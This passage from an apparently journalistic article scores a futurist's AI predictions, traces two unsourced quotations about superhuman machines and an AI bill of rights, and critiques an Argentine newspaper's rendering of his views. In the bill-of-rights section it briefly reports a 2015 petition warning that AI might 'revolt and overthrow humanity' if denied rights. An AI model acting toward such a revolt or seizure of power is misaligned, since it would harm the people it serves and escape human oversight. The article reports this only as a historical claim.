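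His forecast about systems that update themselves has been more accurate. AI companies now use their own models to write much of their code, including code used to build the next models, which is fairly close to what Scott had in mind. But engineers still direct and review the work, and writing code is not self-replication. Models that can program also weaken his suggestion that displaced factory workers learn to code.

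In 2018 he told Dupont that within ten years AI would be everywhere and one AI system would start teaching others, which he called "a profound moment that will change the world". Developers now do this routinely through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The forecast came true, but Scott was late in presenting it as a future development, because Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at Google had described distillation in 2015.

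| Forecast | Made | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation "in full swing" | 2015–16 | 2018 | Too vague to score; US employment rose |
| Half of jobs replaced | 2015–16 | No date | Other people's estimate of what "could" happen; it has not happened |
| Systems that copy and update themselves | 2015–16 | 2020–26 | Partly right: AI writes much of the code, people still supervise |
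| Autonomous AI | Early 2015 | 2040–45 | Not due; "autonomous" has no definition |
| AI everywhere | 2018 | 2028 | Broadly right, though "ubiquitous" sets no threshold |
| AI teaching AI | 2018 | 2028 | Right, but researchers were already doing it |
| Goods "much cheaper" | 2018 | 2028 | Wrong so far: US consumer prices rose by over a quarter from 2018 to 2025 |

Scott's predictions were respectable on the general direction of AI but poor on its economic effects. He deserves only modest credit for predicting that machines would become more capable and more common, since many people who followed the field in 2015 expected the same. His economic forecasts were riskier, and they were too early at best.

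### The two quotations

Two sentences by Scott often appear in lists of AI quotations, but both are hard to trace. In one, he says that by 2035 no human mind will be able to keep up with an AI machine. In the other, he asks "when will we draft an artificial intelligence bill of rights?", what it will consist of, and who will get to decide.

HuffPost's *28 Best Quotes About Artificial Intelligence*, which the business writer Bernard Marr posted on the site's contributor platform in 2017, includes both. It also includes the remark about *The Terminator*, giving Scott three of the 28 entries, more than Musk, Hawking or anyone else. Marr gives sources for some of the quotations, such as Hawking's remark to the BBC, but not for any of Scott's. Marr (2021) reposted the list, still without sources for Scott's remarks. The quotation website openquotes lists the two sentences among lines that clearly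 come from the CBS and Fox interviews, but neither is in the text of those interviews. Scott may have said them in the video that accompanied the Fox article, or elsewhere.

A writer compiling AI quotations in early 2019 spent hours looking for the origin of the 2035 sentence and guessed from its spread online that Scott had said it in about 2015. When the writer asked him, Scott replied that he did not recall when or where he first said it, but that the wording should be "artificial intelligent" machine. The correction does not change the meaning, but it shows that he accepts the sentence as his.

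If he said it in 2015, it is hard to reconcile with his forecast to Fox that year that autonomous AI would arrive between 2040 and 2045. A machine that no human mind can keep up with by 2035 would come five to ten years earlier. The two forecasts are compatible if he meant that machines would outthink people before they could set their own goals, as chess computers have done since the 1990s. But chess computers outthink people only at chess, and without the original context nobody can say which kind of thinking he meant. Given the pace of AI since then, 2035 may even turn out to be cautious for most kinds.

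Compilers of AI quotations interpret Scott's sentence about a bill of rights differently. TechShark's *30+ Famous AI Quotes That Define the Future of Artificial Intelligence* says it is about "laws and rights for sentient machines". Techpoint Africa's *100 of My Favorite Artificial Intelligence Quotes* treats it as a reminder of responsibility and of AI as a social and ethical problem.

TechShark's reading is probably closer to what Scott meant. Another unsourced quote on openquotes has him asking who gets to decide "the robotic bill of rights", and he had told CBS what might happen if people denied machines their freedom. Someone using the initials J.B. also made a cruder version of Scott's backlash argument in an August 2015 petition on the White House website, *Robot Bill of Rights* (J.B., 2015), which asked the government to protect "pre-sentient" AI "before they revolt and overthrow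 humanity".

Since then the phrase has mostly come to mean the opposite, rights that protect people from AI. Nelson and Lander, in *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World*, called for one "to guard against the powerful technologies we have created". Both were then at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which published a white paper, *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, on 4 October 2022. JURIST's *US Releases an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) described it as encouraging but unlikely to "move the needle" yet. The Scott-Morgan Foundation (2024) wrote another, for disabled people who depend on AI to communicate. Scott was probably asking about rights for robots, though a reader today could easily take his question as a prediction of the White House document.

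### The *El Cronista* article

By March 2026, El Cronista, an Argentine business newspaper, had an article online about which jobs will survive AI. It presents Scott as a New York philosopher who foresees deep changes in working life, and its answer is handicrafts. The material comes from the 2018 interview with Dupont and the 2023 podcast, plus some undated lines about robots that will cook our food and walk our dogs. The article gives the years of both conversations, but the present tense around them makes his older remarks look like a current expert forecast. To establish his authority, it adds that Scott advises several Fortune 500 companies, a claim that comes from his own website.

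The Spanish translation also softens Scott's claim. He told Dupont that people would find their skills were no longer needed because AI "can do them better". The translation reads "puede mejorarlos", meaning that AI can improve them, which doesn't explain why the skills would no longer be needed.

Scott told Dupont that things made by human hands would become a luxury, and that many people would turn to making them because they really wanted to. He did not say that craft work would be a refuge from automation. The newspaper's writer, who admits to "una interpretación optimista", turned his remarks into a prediction about which jobs are safe. Luxuries are a poor basis for that prediction because they depend on a small number of buyers with money to spare, and workers who have just lost their jobs to robots are unlikely to be among them.
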